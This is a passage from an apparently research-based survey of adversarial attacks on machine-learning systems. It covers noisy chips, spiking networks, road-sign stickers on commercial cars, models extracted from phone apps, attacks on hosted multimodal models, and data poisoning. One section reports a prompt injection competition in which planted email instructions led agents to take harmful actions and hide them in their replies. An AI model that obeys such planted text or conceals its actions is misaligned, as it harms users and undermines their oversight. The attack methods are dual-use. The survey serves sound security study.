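gradient ≈ (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(x + δ; θ, hᵢ), y), for i = 1 to m

Each PGD step then follows the averaged gradient. Its random error is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of runs, so averaging 100 runs makes the error ten times smaller. The CW-EOT attack on deepfake detectors used the same method, but with random rotations and shifts of the image instead of hardware noise.

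The linear classifier with 1,000 inputs and weights between −0.1 and 0.1 illustrates how little noise can hide from an attacker. If read noise adds a random error to each weight with a standard deviation of 0.03, nearly a third of the largest weight, the score moves by about 0.55 on each run. That is slightly more than the ordinary spread of scores, so about a quarter of the answers on clean inputs would change. An attacker who reads the noisy weights only once will get some signs wrong, but mostly those of small weights, which affect the score least. The attack therefore still shifts the average score by almost 1.4 instead of the full 1.5. Averaging 25 readings recovers nearly all of the remaining difference.

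Noise can still lower an attack's success rate, and averaging cannot remove this effect. If an attack moves the average score only to −0.2, just past the boundary, then with noise of 0.55 the network is wrong on about 64% of runs and right on the rest. This will not help much if the attacker can submit the image repeatedly or if the budget allows a larger shift. In a deep network, the gradient can vary more from run to run than in this example, so an attacker may need more samples.

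Lammie and colleagues do not describe averaging the attack's gradients over repeated noisy runs. They tested finished attacks ten times on the noisy targets, but only to measure how reliably the attacks worked. Their hardware-in-the-loop PGD did average out some noise, because it used a good estimate of the weights from 2,000 measurements per crossbar and, to a lesser extent, because each step met fresh noise. However, it combined those weights with layer values recorded on single noisy runs. The analogue chip's remaining advantage over the digital chip could therefore be real protection or an effect of incomplete averaging. To separate the two, researchers would have to average the gradients over more runs until the attack stopped improving, then compare its success with the digital result at the same budget.

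Earlier simulations give some reason to expect the advantage to shrink. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) proposed in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* that errors in crossbars protect ordinary networks by obscuring their gradients and parameters. According to Tao and colleagues, whose team overlapped with theirs, the protection was substantial when the attacker did not know about the analogue hardware, but much weaker when the attacker had access to it.

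Tao and colleagues tested whether crossbars would help adversarially trained networks. On clean images, the simulated analogue errors reduced these networks' accuracy by about twice as much as they reduced that of ordinary networks. Under PGD, the crossbars improved accuracy by 5% to 10%, but only when the attacker's budget was larger than the one used in training. Under the Square attack, they improved accuracy by up to 30% at large budgets but reduced robustness at small ones. In all these tests, the attacker built the examples for accurate digital hardware, so the gains show that some existing attacks fail on a crossbar but are little evidence about new attacks built for it.

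### How spiking networks compute

Spiking networks change the neuron itself. An ordinary neuron outputs a number, whereas a spiking neuron outputs either a pulse or nothing at each moment. It keeps a running total called the membrane potential, which rises when pulses arrive and leaks away between them. Once the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and starts again from zero. As *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) gives it, the rule at time step t is

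u[t] = τ · u[t − 1] · (1 − s[t − 1]) + Σ weight · incoming pulse + bias

s[t] = 1 if u[t] ≥ V, and 0 otherwise

where u is the potential, τ is the share of it that remains after each step, V is the threshold and s is the outgoing pulse. The factor (1 − s[t − 1]) resets the total after a pulse. In a classifier, the class whose output neuron fires most often usually wins.

Like rounding, a neuron's threshold erases some small changes in the input and enlarges others. For example, suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and keeps half its potential at each step. If it receives 0.6 at every step, its potential goes 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, and it fires on every third step. If an attacker raises the input to 0.7, the potential goes 0.7, 1.05, and the neuron fires on every second step. Increasing the input by one sixth has therefore produced 50% more pulses. An increase from 0.4 to 0.45 would have no effect,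 because the potential would never reach 1.

Neuromorphic chips, which are designed for spiking networks, save energy because they do almost no work when there are no pulses. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) points out that this also lets an attacker drain a battery with inputs that cause extra pulses. These chips suit event cameras, which send a signal only when a pixel becomes brighter or darker. The input is a sparse set of ones and zeros in space and time, so an attacker cannot add a faint pattern to it and has to add or delete whole events, up to the number the attack budget allows.

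### Attacks designed for spikes

A threshold turns a spiking neuron's output into a step, as rounding does to activations, so FGSM and PGD have no useful gradient to follow. Developers face the same problem in training, so they replace the step's gradient with that of a smooth curve, called a surrogate gradient (unrelated to a surrogate model). A product does not need this curve to run, so an attacker who obtains the weights may not know which curve the developers used.

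This provides little protection, because an attacker can choose another curve. Lun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, derive one from how the network's potentials vary while it runs:

∂s/∂u ≈ exp(−(u − V − b)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

This is a bell curve whose width σ is the standard deviation of the potentials. It gives the most weight to neurons close to firing, and covers a wider band of them in networks with more varied potentials. Most potentials lie below the threshold, so a curve centred on V would mainly push silent neurons to fire. Lun and colleagues shift the centre up by b = σ/2 to balance this. With this curve, they report a 100% attack success rate on ImageNet without using the original surrogate gradient.

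For event data they add a search over individual pixels:

1. Use the gradient to find pixels where switching a 0 to 1, or a 1 to 0, should help the attack.
2. Test the most promising ones by actually switching them and measuring the effect.
3. Keep adding changes until the network's answer is wrong.
4. Remove the changes that turn out to be unnecessary.

On CIFAR10-DVS, a set of event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 images, this attack fooled the network in 82% of cases by altering only 0.24% of the pixels. The success rates show that spiking networks can be fooled, but they don't establish whether these networks are more or less vulnerable than ordinary ones, because a limit on the number of changed events has no exact equivalent in a limit on brightness changes.

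Two other groups have published attacks on spiking networks. In *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2025) altered the camera's raw event stream and reported higher success rates than earlier methods on four datasets. In *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025) worked directly with spikes and designed two attacks, one tailored to each input and one that produces a reusable patch.

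Some spiking networks are also random, because they turn each pixel into a random series of pulses, with more pulses for brighter pixels. The averaging method should work on these networks too, averaging over the random pulses instead of hardware noise.

Attacks have also succeeded on physical spiking chips. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (2021), Büchel, Lenz and colleagues adapted two image attacks to event data. One searches for a few changes that fool the network, and the other produces a patch that pushes any input towards a chosen answer. They developed the attacks on recordings of handwritten digits and hand gestures, with full access to the network and its gradients. They then confirmed that the altered inputs also fooled a network on a neuromorphic chip, which they believed was the first such demonstration on neuromorphic hardware.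 Raptis and Stratigopoulos cite their own September 2026 conference paper as a demonstration on Intel's Loihi chip.

In the 2021 experiment, adversarial examples built in software also worked on the chip, as one would expect of a digital neuromorphic chip that follows the same firing rule as the software.

### When a spiking detector fails differently

A platform can also change what an attack does to a network. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) attacked four spiking object detectors and compared them with conventional detectors, using the first 1,000 images of a standard test set. Object detectors draw a labelled box around each object they find. The PGD attack was meant to lower the detectors' total confidence, so a successful attack should make the boxes disappear.

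Under an attack with a budget of 8/255, the spiking detector EMS-YOLO kept 71% of its detections, but its accuracy fell from 0.528 to 0.042. The accuracy score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed objects and false detections. In one image, the attack replaced five correct boxes with five that contained no object. YOLOv3-tiny, the conventional detector from which EMS-YOLO takes its final stage, lost nearly all its detections under the same attack.

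| Detector | Attack | Budget | Detections removed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO (spiking) | PGD, 10 steps | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| EMS-YOLO (spiking) | PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| EMS-YOLO (spiking) | PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| EMS-YOLO (spiking) | APGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| SpikeYOLO (spiking) | PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 85.6% | 91.1% |
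| YOLOv3-tiny (conventional) | PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 99.6% | 95.9% |

APGD, a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, removed 89% of EMS-YOLO's detections, which made its failure look much more like that of the other detectors. Accuracy was close to zero under both attacks. EMS-YOLO is therefore hardly more robust than YOLOv3-tiny, but its errors are harder to notice under a weak attack.

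The top three rows suggest that the remaining boxes survived partly because the attack searched poorly. Any change allowed under a budget of 2/255 is also allowed under 8/255, so an attacker with the larger budget could have removed at least 75% of the detections by reusing the smaller perturbations. Ten steps of PGD removed only 29%. Kang and Baek reject misleading gradients as the explanation, partly because more steps removed more detections. But more steps would also remove more detections if ten were too few for a thorough search.

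Kang and Baek link EMS-YOLO's unusual failure to the kind of computation neuromorphic chips perform. It was the only one of the four detectors that met all their conditions for running on such a chip: it sends only binary pulses, needs additions but no multiplications, and avoids large matrix products. Because only one detector met the conditions, the cause could equally be its design or training. Its main network also differs from that of YOLOv3-tiny. Kang and Baek call the link an observation and do not claim that the conditions cause the failure. They ran the detectors on graphics processors, so the experiment tested spiking arithmetic in software, not a physical spiking chip.

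The difference could still matter in a car. Some monitoring software treats a sudden drop in the number of detections as a sign of attack. It would probably flag an attack that stopped YOLOv3-tiny from reporting objects, but it could miss one that kept most of EMS-YOLO's boxes and moved them to the wrong places.

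## Do attacks work on deployed products?

Monitoring software is one of several obstacles between an adversarial example and a harmful result. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave the altered image to the network as a file. Someone who wants to fool a passing car has to alter an object that the camera will see, and the alteration then goes through printing, lighting, the lens, resizing and compression before it reaches the network. Small changes often disappear along the way, though large visible patterns survive better. Other software then decides what to do with the network's output. In the broadest test on commercial cars, only 2 of 30 attacks worked. Phone apps and hosted models are more exposed, because an attacker can often extract the model or send it a file directly.

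### From a file to the network's input

A printer cannot reproduce every colour exactly. An error of a few brightness steps may be as large as a faint perturbation, but it hardly matters for a black sticker on a red sign. Brighter light multiplies all the values in a picture by roughly the same factor, so the perturbation and the sticker both mostly keep their shape. A change of angle shifts and squeezes the pattern, which can ruin a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions, while a sticker remains visible, though distorted.

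Resizing damages fine detail in particular. Suppose an attacker moves every pixel in an image up or down by 8 brightness steps, and software then shrinks the image by averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels. If the directions within a block are unrelated, most of the changes cancel, and the average typically moves by only 2 steps. By contrast, a patch 40 pixels wide, made of areas of solid colour, shrinks to 10 pixels but keeps its colours. Distance has a similar effect to resizing, because a sign twice as far away covers half as many pixels in each direction. JPEG compression also discards fine variation between neighbouring pixels.

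Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much of an attack survives these steps. They printed altered ImageNet images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and cropped the photos automatically. They then classified the photos with Inception v3, the network they had built the attacks for. They used FGSM, the basic iterative method, and a least-likely-class attack, which repeatedly pushes an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

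Each row of the table shows the network's accuracy on 102 randomly chosen images. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that stopped working after the images were printed and photographed.

| Attack | Largest change, in brightness steps | Attacked files | Photos of attacked images | Photos of clean images | Attacks destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
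| FGSM | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |

The least-likely-class attack was the strongest when the classifier was given the image files directly, but the weakest when it was given photographs of printed images. With changes of up to 4 steps, photographs of the attacked images were almost as easy to classify as photographs of clean ones. FGSM did less damage to files, but at 16 steps, printing and photographing hardly weakened it. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy.

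An attack that makes the network confidently wrong on an image file may still fail when the image is photographed. In a further test, the researchers kept only images that the network classified correctly when clean and misclassified with at least 80% confidence when attacked. The network's accuracy on the photographs was 5.1% with FGSM at 16 steps and 87.5% with the least-likely-class attack.

Kurakin and colleagues also distorted 1,000 images digitally, applying each type of distortion separately. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks, and less than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks. None of these attacks was designed with the camera in mind, so an attacker who prepared for it should do better.

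### Objects and road signs

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, designed adversarial examples to work when photographed. They used expectation over transformation, which attackers can also use against noisy chips, to average over viewpoints, distances, lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. For a solid object, the attacker controls the surface pattern. Each pixel in a rendered view is a weighted sum of points on that pattern plus a constant, so the attacker can trace the gradient back from the image to the pattern.

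The team 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with patterns meant to make Inception v3 classify them as a rifle and an espresso, respectively. They took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16 and correctly in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59, as another wrong object in 31 and correctly in 10. It classified the unaltered prints correctly every time.

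Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger, more visible perturbation to work across a wider range of conditions. In simulation, their attacks on 3D objects needed an average colour change about a hundred times as large as their attacks on flat images did, and still succeeded less often (83.4% of views, compared with 96.4%).

A road sign adds further constraints. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out that an attacker cannot change the scenery behind a sign and that a camera may not register a very faint pattern. They therefore designed visible black and white stickers that look like graffiti. They computed the pattern from real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, and from artificial variations, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce well.

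The stickers made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a different sign, chosen by the researchers, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves rather than taking it from a car, knew its weights, and gave it images already cropped to the sign. A car's detector has to find the sign in the whole scene first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, a paper from the same year, made this objection in its title. Eykholt's team replied that they had only attacked classifiers, and later extended their method to the YOLO detector.

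An attacker with access to the camera can put the pattern on it instead of on an object. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), researchers stuck a printed pattern of dots on a camera and left the objects in the scene unaltered. A ResNet-50 network then gave the attacker's chosen answer in most frames of two test videos.

### Four commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions, and claimed this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Testing one car cannot establish how common the weakness is, so Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

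Wang's team tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They did not reveal which results belonged to which car. They reproduced three published attacks designed to hide signs from detectors, including a version of Eykholt's. They developed each attack using two public surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the patterns as patches for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs.

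The researchers drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs correctly in all three runs.

| Car and sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Does the car store a detected sign? |
|---|---|---|
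| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Both successful attacks worked in all three runs on the same car's stop-sign function, but neither worked on its speed-limit function or on the other car that recognises stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Errors in reproducing the attacks probably don't explain the gap, because the reproduced attacks worked about as well as the published versions, or better, when checked under the original conditions.

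Three runs leave a lot of uncertainty about each combination, since an attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three about one time in three. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the sales of all five brands to get this figure, although they tested only one model from each of four of them. The study does establish that a published attack can work reliably on one commercial car and fail on others.

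### When the car stores what it saw

Ordinary tracking software keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but Wang's team found that three of the four cars kept detections for longer. They displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. The car still treated the sign as present until it had passed that spot.

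This makes a sign harder to hide. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of m periods, each just long enough for the car to detect and store it, and an attack succeeds in each period with probability f. To hide a real sign, it has to succeed every time. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If the periods are independent, the chances are

hide a real sign: fᵐ

create a false sign: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

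With f = 0.5 and m = 5, an attack has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign and about a 97% chance of creating one. Averaging success over all the frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to outdoor tests on public detectors. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the Eykholt attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It worked almost perfectly from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Once the calculation allowed for memory, the attack's estimated success fell to 6.6%. Another attack, used on detectors it was not built for, had an estimated success of 12.4% at hiding a sign and 64.2% at creating one. The true figures for hiding may be higher because the periods are not independent. A patch that fools a detector at one distance probably has a better chance at the next.

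Memory cannot explain every failed attack on the commercial cars. Car 1 stores nothing, yet it resisted all six attacks, while Car 2 stores stop signs and two attacks fooled it. The cars must differ in some other way, perhaps in the network or in how they process the camera's images. The other tests do not show whether the network recognised the altered sign throughout or misread it in most frames and got it right once, in which case the surrounding software hid the model's failure.

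The slow driving also helped the cars that store signs. At 5 mph a car has about 22 seconds to detect a sign over 50 metres, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. Hiding attacks might therefore work more often at road speed. The team did not try to make the cars display false signs, an attack that memory should make easier.

### Models inside phone apps

Carmakers keep their networks secret, but an app that runs a network on the phone has to include the weights. For *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) searched 62,822 Android apps and extracted 267 working models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for small devices. Of these, 182 were identical to another model in both design and weights. Among the remaining 85, about 61% closely resembled the design of a public pretrained model, which suggests that many developers had retrained part of a public model.

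An attacker can therefore look for the public parent and use it as a surrogate. Huang's team tried this on ten apps and fooled all ten models at least some of the time, though only 23% of the altered images produced a wrong answer. That success rate was more than three times as high as for attacks made without knowledge of the parent. Attacks also worked better the more closely the app's model resembled its parent, as expected if retraining moves the decision boundary. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) built closer surrogates by working out how the developers had adapted the public model and training a similar two-class network.

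These attacks used surrogates partly because TensorFlow Lite can run a network but cannot compute its gradient. Zhou, Gao and colleagues showed in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) that this gives little protection. Their tool converts an extracted model back into a form that supports gradients, and it worked on 92.6% of 244 models. Direct access to the gradient raised the attack success rate from 10.23% to 89.03%, with perturbations a hundred times smaller. The compiled format had made the gradient unavailable to attackers without removing the weakness in θ.

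Encryption does not reliably keep the weights secret. According to an earlier survey cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025), 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models, and researchers could still extract 66% of the protected ones. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps by running each app's own code, a method that can get past licence checks.

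The success rates for these attacks apply when an altered image reaches the model as a file. If the app accepts only live pictures from the camera, the perturbation also has to survive being photographed. The effect of a wrong answer depends on how the rest of the software uses it. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) lists hundreds of models built into Apple devices for tasks such as sorting text messages and analysing photos. Other parts of the system treat these models' outputs as ground truth, so a wrong answer may not be checked again. The models are harder to obtain than those in ordinary apps, because an attacker needs Apple's firmware files or a jailbroken device (one with its built-in restrictions removed).

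### Altered images and hosted models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their largest models on their own servers, where outsiders cannot inspect the weights or the steps that prepare an uploaded image. Outsiders can still send the model an image file, so an attack does not have to survive being printed or photographed.

In most recent tests on these multimodal models, which accept images and text, researchers choose a source picture and a target picture, such as a panda and a dog. They alter the source until public surrogate models represent it much like the target, then ask the hosted model to describe the altered picture. They score the description from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the target and count scores above a threshold as successes.

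*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five models, each tested with 1,000 pairs of pictures: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On GPT-5.6 Luna the rate was 55.7%, compared with 25.0% for the better of two earlier attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Attacks also work on the ordinary chat products. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

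These rates depend heavily on the threshold. At a strict threshold of 0.9, which requires an almost complete match, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded 3.3% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 12.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For three other models, the researchers also tested a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

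| Model | Success, standard mode | Success, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 4.6% |

Thinking made little difference, perhaps because the model reasons from a representation of the image that the attack has already changed.

The 66.7% success rate must come from a threshold below 0.9, because the average similarity score in that experiment was 0.542. If two thirds of the descriptions had scored at least 0.9, the average would have been at least 0.6. Many of the descriptions counted as successes therefore probably mix features of both pictures. This makes the rate hard to compare with results from older experiments on ImageNet networks, where attacks had to produce one exact label out of a thousand and rarely transferred.

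The evidence does not show that each new generation of models resists attacks better than the last. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both pictures and captions, then asked models whether the two matched. The small GPT-5 models resisted better than the small GPT-4.1 models, but the attack on Claude worked better on version 4.7 than on 4.6.

A wrong description is a failure of the model, but it harms someone only if a person or program relies on it. A user who uploads an altered image of a panda mostly affects their own chat session. The risk is greater when a model checks images on behalf of other people or acts on images that strangers have put on a website.

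### Instructions hidden in data

Language models have a related weakness, called indirect prompt injection, that attackers can exploit without gradients or faint perturbations. An attacker plants instructions in an email, for example, and a model that processes the email may follow them. An email program can display a command without carrying it out, but a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the email as one sequence, and computes its reply from all of it. Markers can show where each part came from, and training can teach the model to give some parts more authority. But the markers are themselves only inputs to the learned function, so nothing guarantees that the model will treat the email purely as data.

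Indirect prompt injection matters most for agents, models that can take actions such as sending messages, changing files or clicking buttons. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, programming and operating a computer through its screen. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an assistant to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

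Participants succeeded 8,648 times and fooled every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Both models now have successors. A rate of 0.5% is one success in every 200 attempts, which is not much of an obstacle if planting an attempt takes no more effort than sending an email. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so participants did not run out of working attacks.

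The headline rates understate how often the agents did something harmful because they count only the actions that the reply concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 took it in about 2% of attempts and hid it in about a quarter of those. The model has still failed when its reply reveals the action, though the user then has a chance to undo the damage.

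More capable models were not clearly safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a test of difficult science questions was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

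To measure transfer, the organisers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 of these attacks that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, whereas none of those that had originally worked on Qwen3 succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

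Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks strong enough to beat a robust model exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But the high transfer rates could have other causes. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only about a third of the scenarios in the main competition, and these may have been the easiest to attack on every model. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. The results are also less repeatable than those for images, since many attacks did not work reliably when the organisers reran them on the same model.

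Real attackers would usually have a harder task. The participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, while someone sending a malicious email would have to guess both. However, each attempt lasted only one turn, so participants could revise an attack and try the scenario again but could not follow up in the same conversation. The paper's authors included employees of several companies whose models were tested, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which should have limited any bias in which models they attacked.

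A product can still stop a harmful action after the model has chosen it, for instance by refusing the agent permission or asking the user to confirm. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such limits, along with designs that prevent untrusted text from deciding which actions the agent takes. Permissions work best against actions unrelated to the agent's job, but the competition's harmful actions were deliberately close to the task at hand. An assistant that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, and the same permission lets it mark the message about the deadline.

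## How do training data put weaknesses into a network?

An attacker who hides instructions in an email is working against a finished model. Training data can put weaknesses into a model before anyone uses it, by accident as well as by design. Training turns a dataset D and a random seed s into weights:

θ = train(D, s)

The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. After training, engineers copy the trained weights θ to phones, cars and servers, so they also copy anything harmful that the network learned from the training data D.

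The linear classifier from earlier sections shows how one example affects the weights. Suppose the classifier turns its score into a probability that the answer is "person", p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). With the usual loss for this kind of model, a training step on one example changes weight wᵢ by

α · (y − p) · xᵢ

where α is the step size and y is 1 if the label is "person" and 0 if it is not. An example therefore moves a weight only if the matching input is not zero, and it moves the weight less as the classifier becomes surer of the label.

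### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the training data and on similar test data, but fails in other conditions. A network can learn one without any attacker being involved. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. For example, an image network may learn to use the background of a picture, as *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes, and then give a different answer when the same object appears against another background.

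*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, so the marks predicted the diagnosis very well. But a clinic would want to use the network before a doctor had marked anything.

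D'Amour's team measured a shortcut in BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. They trained 100 versions, differing only in their random seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. They then compared each version's rating for "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" with its rating for "a doctor is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model that did not associate professions with gender would rate both pairs about equally. In these models, the difference between the ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each profession, at 0.3 in some versions and 0.7 in others. All the versions did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings.

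### Why models with equal test scores behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Developers can't tell from these scores which model to prefer, although some may perform much worse once deployed.

Suppose a linear classifier for skin lesions has one input for an irregular edge and one for an ink mark, and the two always occur together in the training and test images. Its score on these images depends only on the sum of the two weights, so the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) give the same answer on every image. Training changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. The random seed, rather than the data, therefore determines how much the classifier relies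 on the edge and how much on the ink. A classifier with weights (0, 2) ignores the edge, so it would give an unmarked cancer the same score as unmarked healthy skin.

Something similar happens in genetics, where some variants nearly always occur together and a linear model can use any of them. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure, each using a different selection of variants from these groups. The models did about equally well on British people, who made up most of the training data. Their accuracy varied far more on other people, and how well a model did on British people hardly predicted how well it did on the others (rank correlation 0.135).

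They also trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds and tested them on distorted images. ObjectNet is a separate collection of images that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
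| Strong change of contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies differed about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would do best on pixelated ones. But underspecification explains only these differences between copies. Every copy lost more than half its accuracy on pixelated images, so most of the failure must come from what the copies had in common, such as the data and the design of the network.

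Underspecification can also show up when the platform changes. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the seed. The networks' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital could therefore have two networks with the same test score, only one of which works well with its camera.

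Shortcuts also differ in how retraining a network for a new chip affects them. If the doctors who drew the ink marks used information that is not in the image, the most accurate network has to use the ink, and retraining on the same data will bring the shortcut back. If the edge and the ink predict the label equally well, retraining with a new seed may strengthen or weaken the shortcut, and engineers cannot tell which from the test score. If they copy the old weights instead of retraining, both kinds of shortcut remain.

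### Poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data to change what a model learns. The attacker may only want the model to favour something. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted comments in public discussions that a language model would later train on, each favouring one of two rival entities. A model with 65 million parameters preferred the entity favoured in the comments 55.3% of the time when trained without them. That rose to 58.3% when the comments made up 0.001% of the training text, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. Further training to follow instructions reduced the effect, especially in larger models. The figures are averages over only three pairs of entities.

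An attacker could also try to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predicted clean text after training on partly corrupted text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the share of training text that was corrupted.

The simplest theory makes that power 2. Take a model with one weight, θ, and suppose the loss is θ²/2 on clean data and (θ − 1)²/2 on poisoned data. Training on the mixture minimises

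(1 − r) · θ²/2 + r · (θ − 1)²/2

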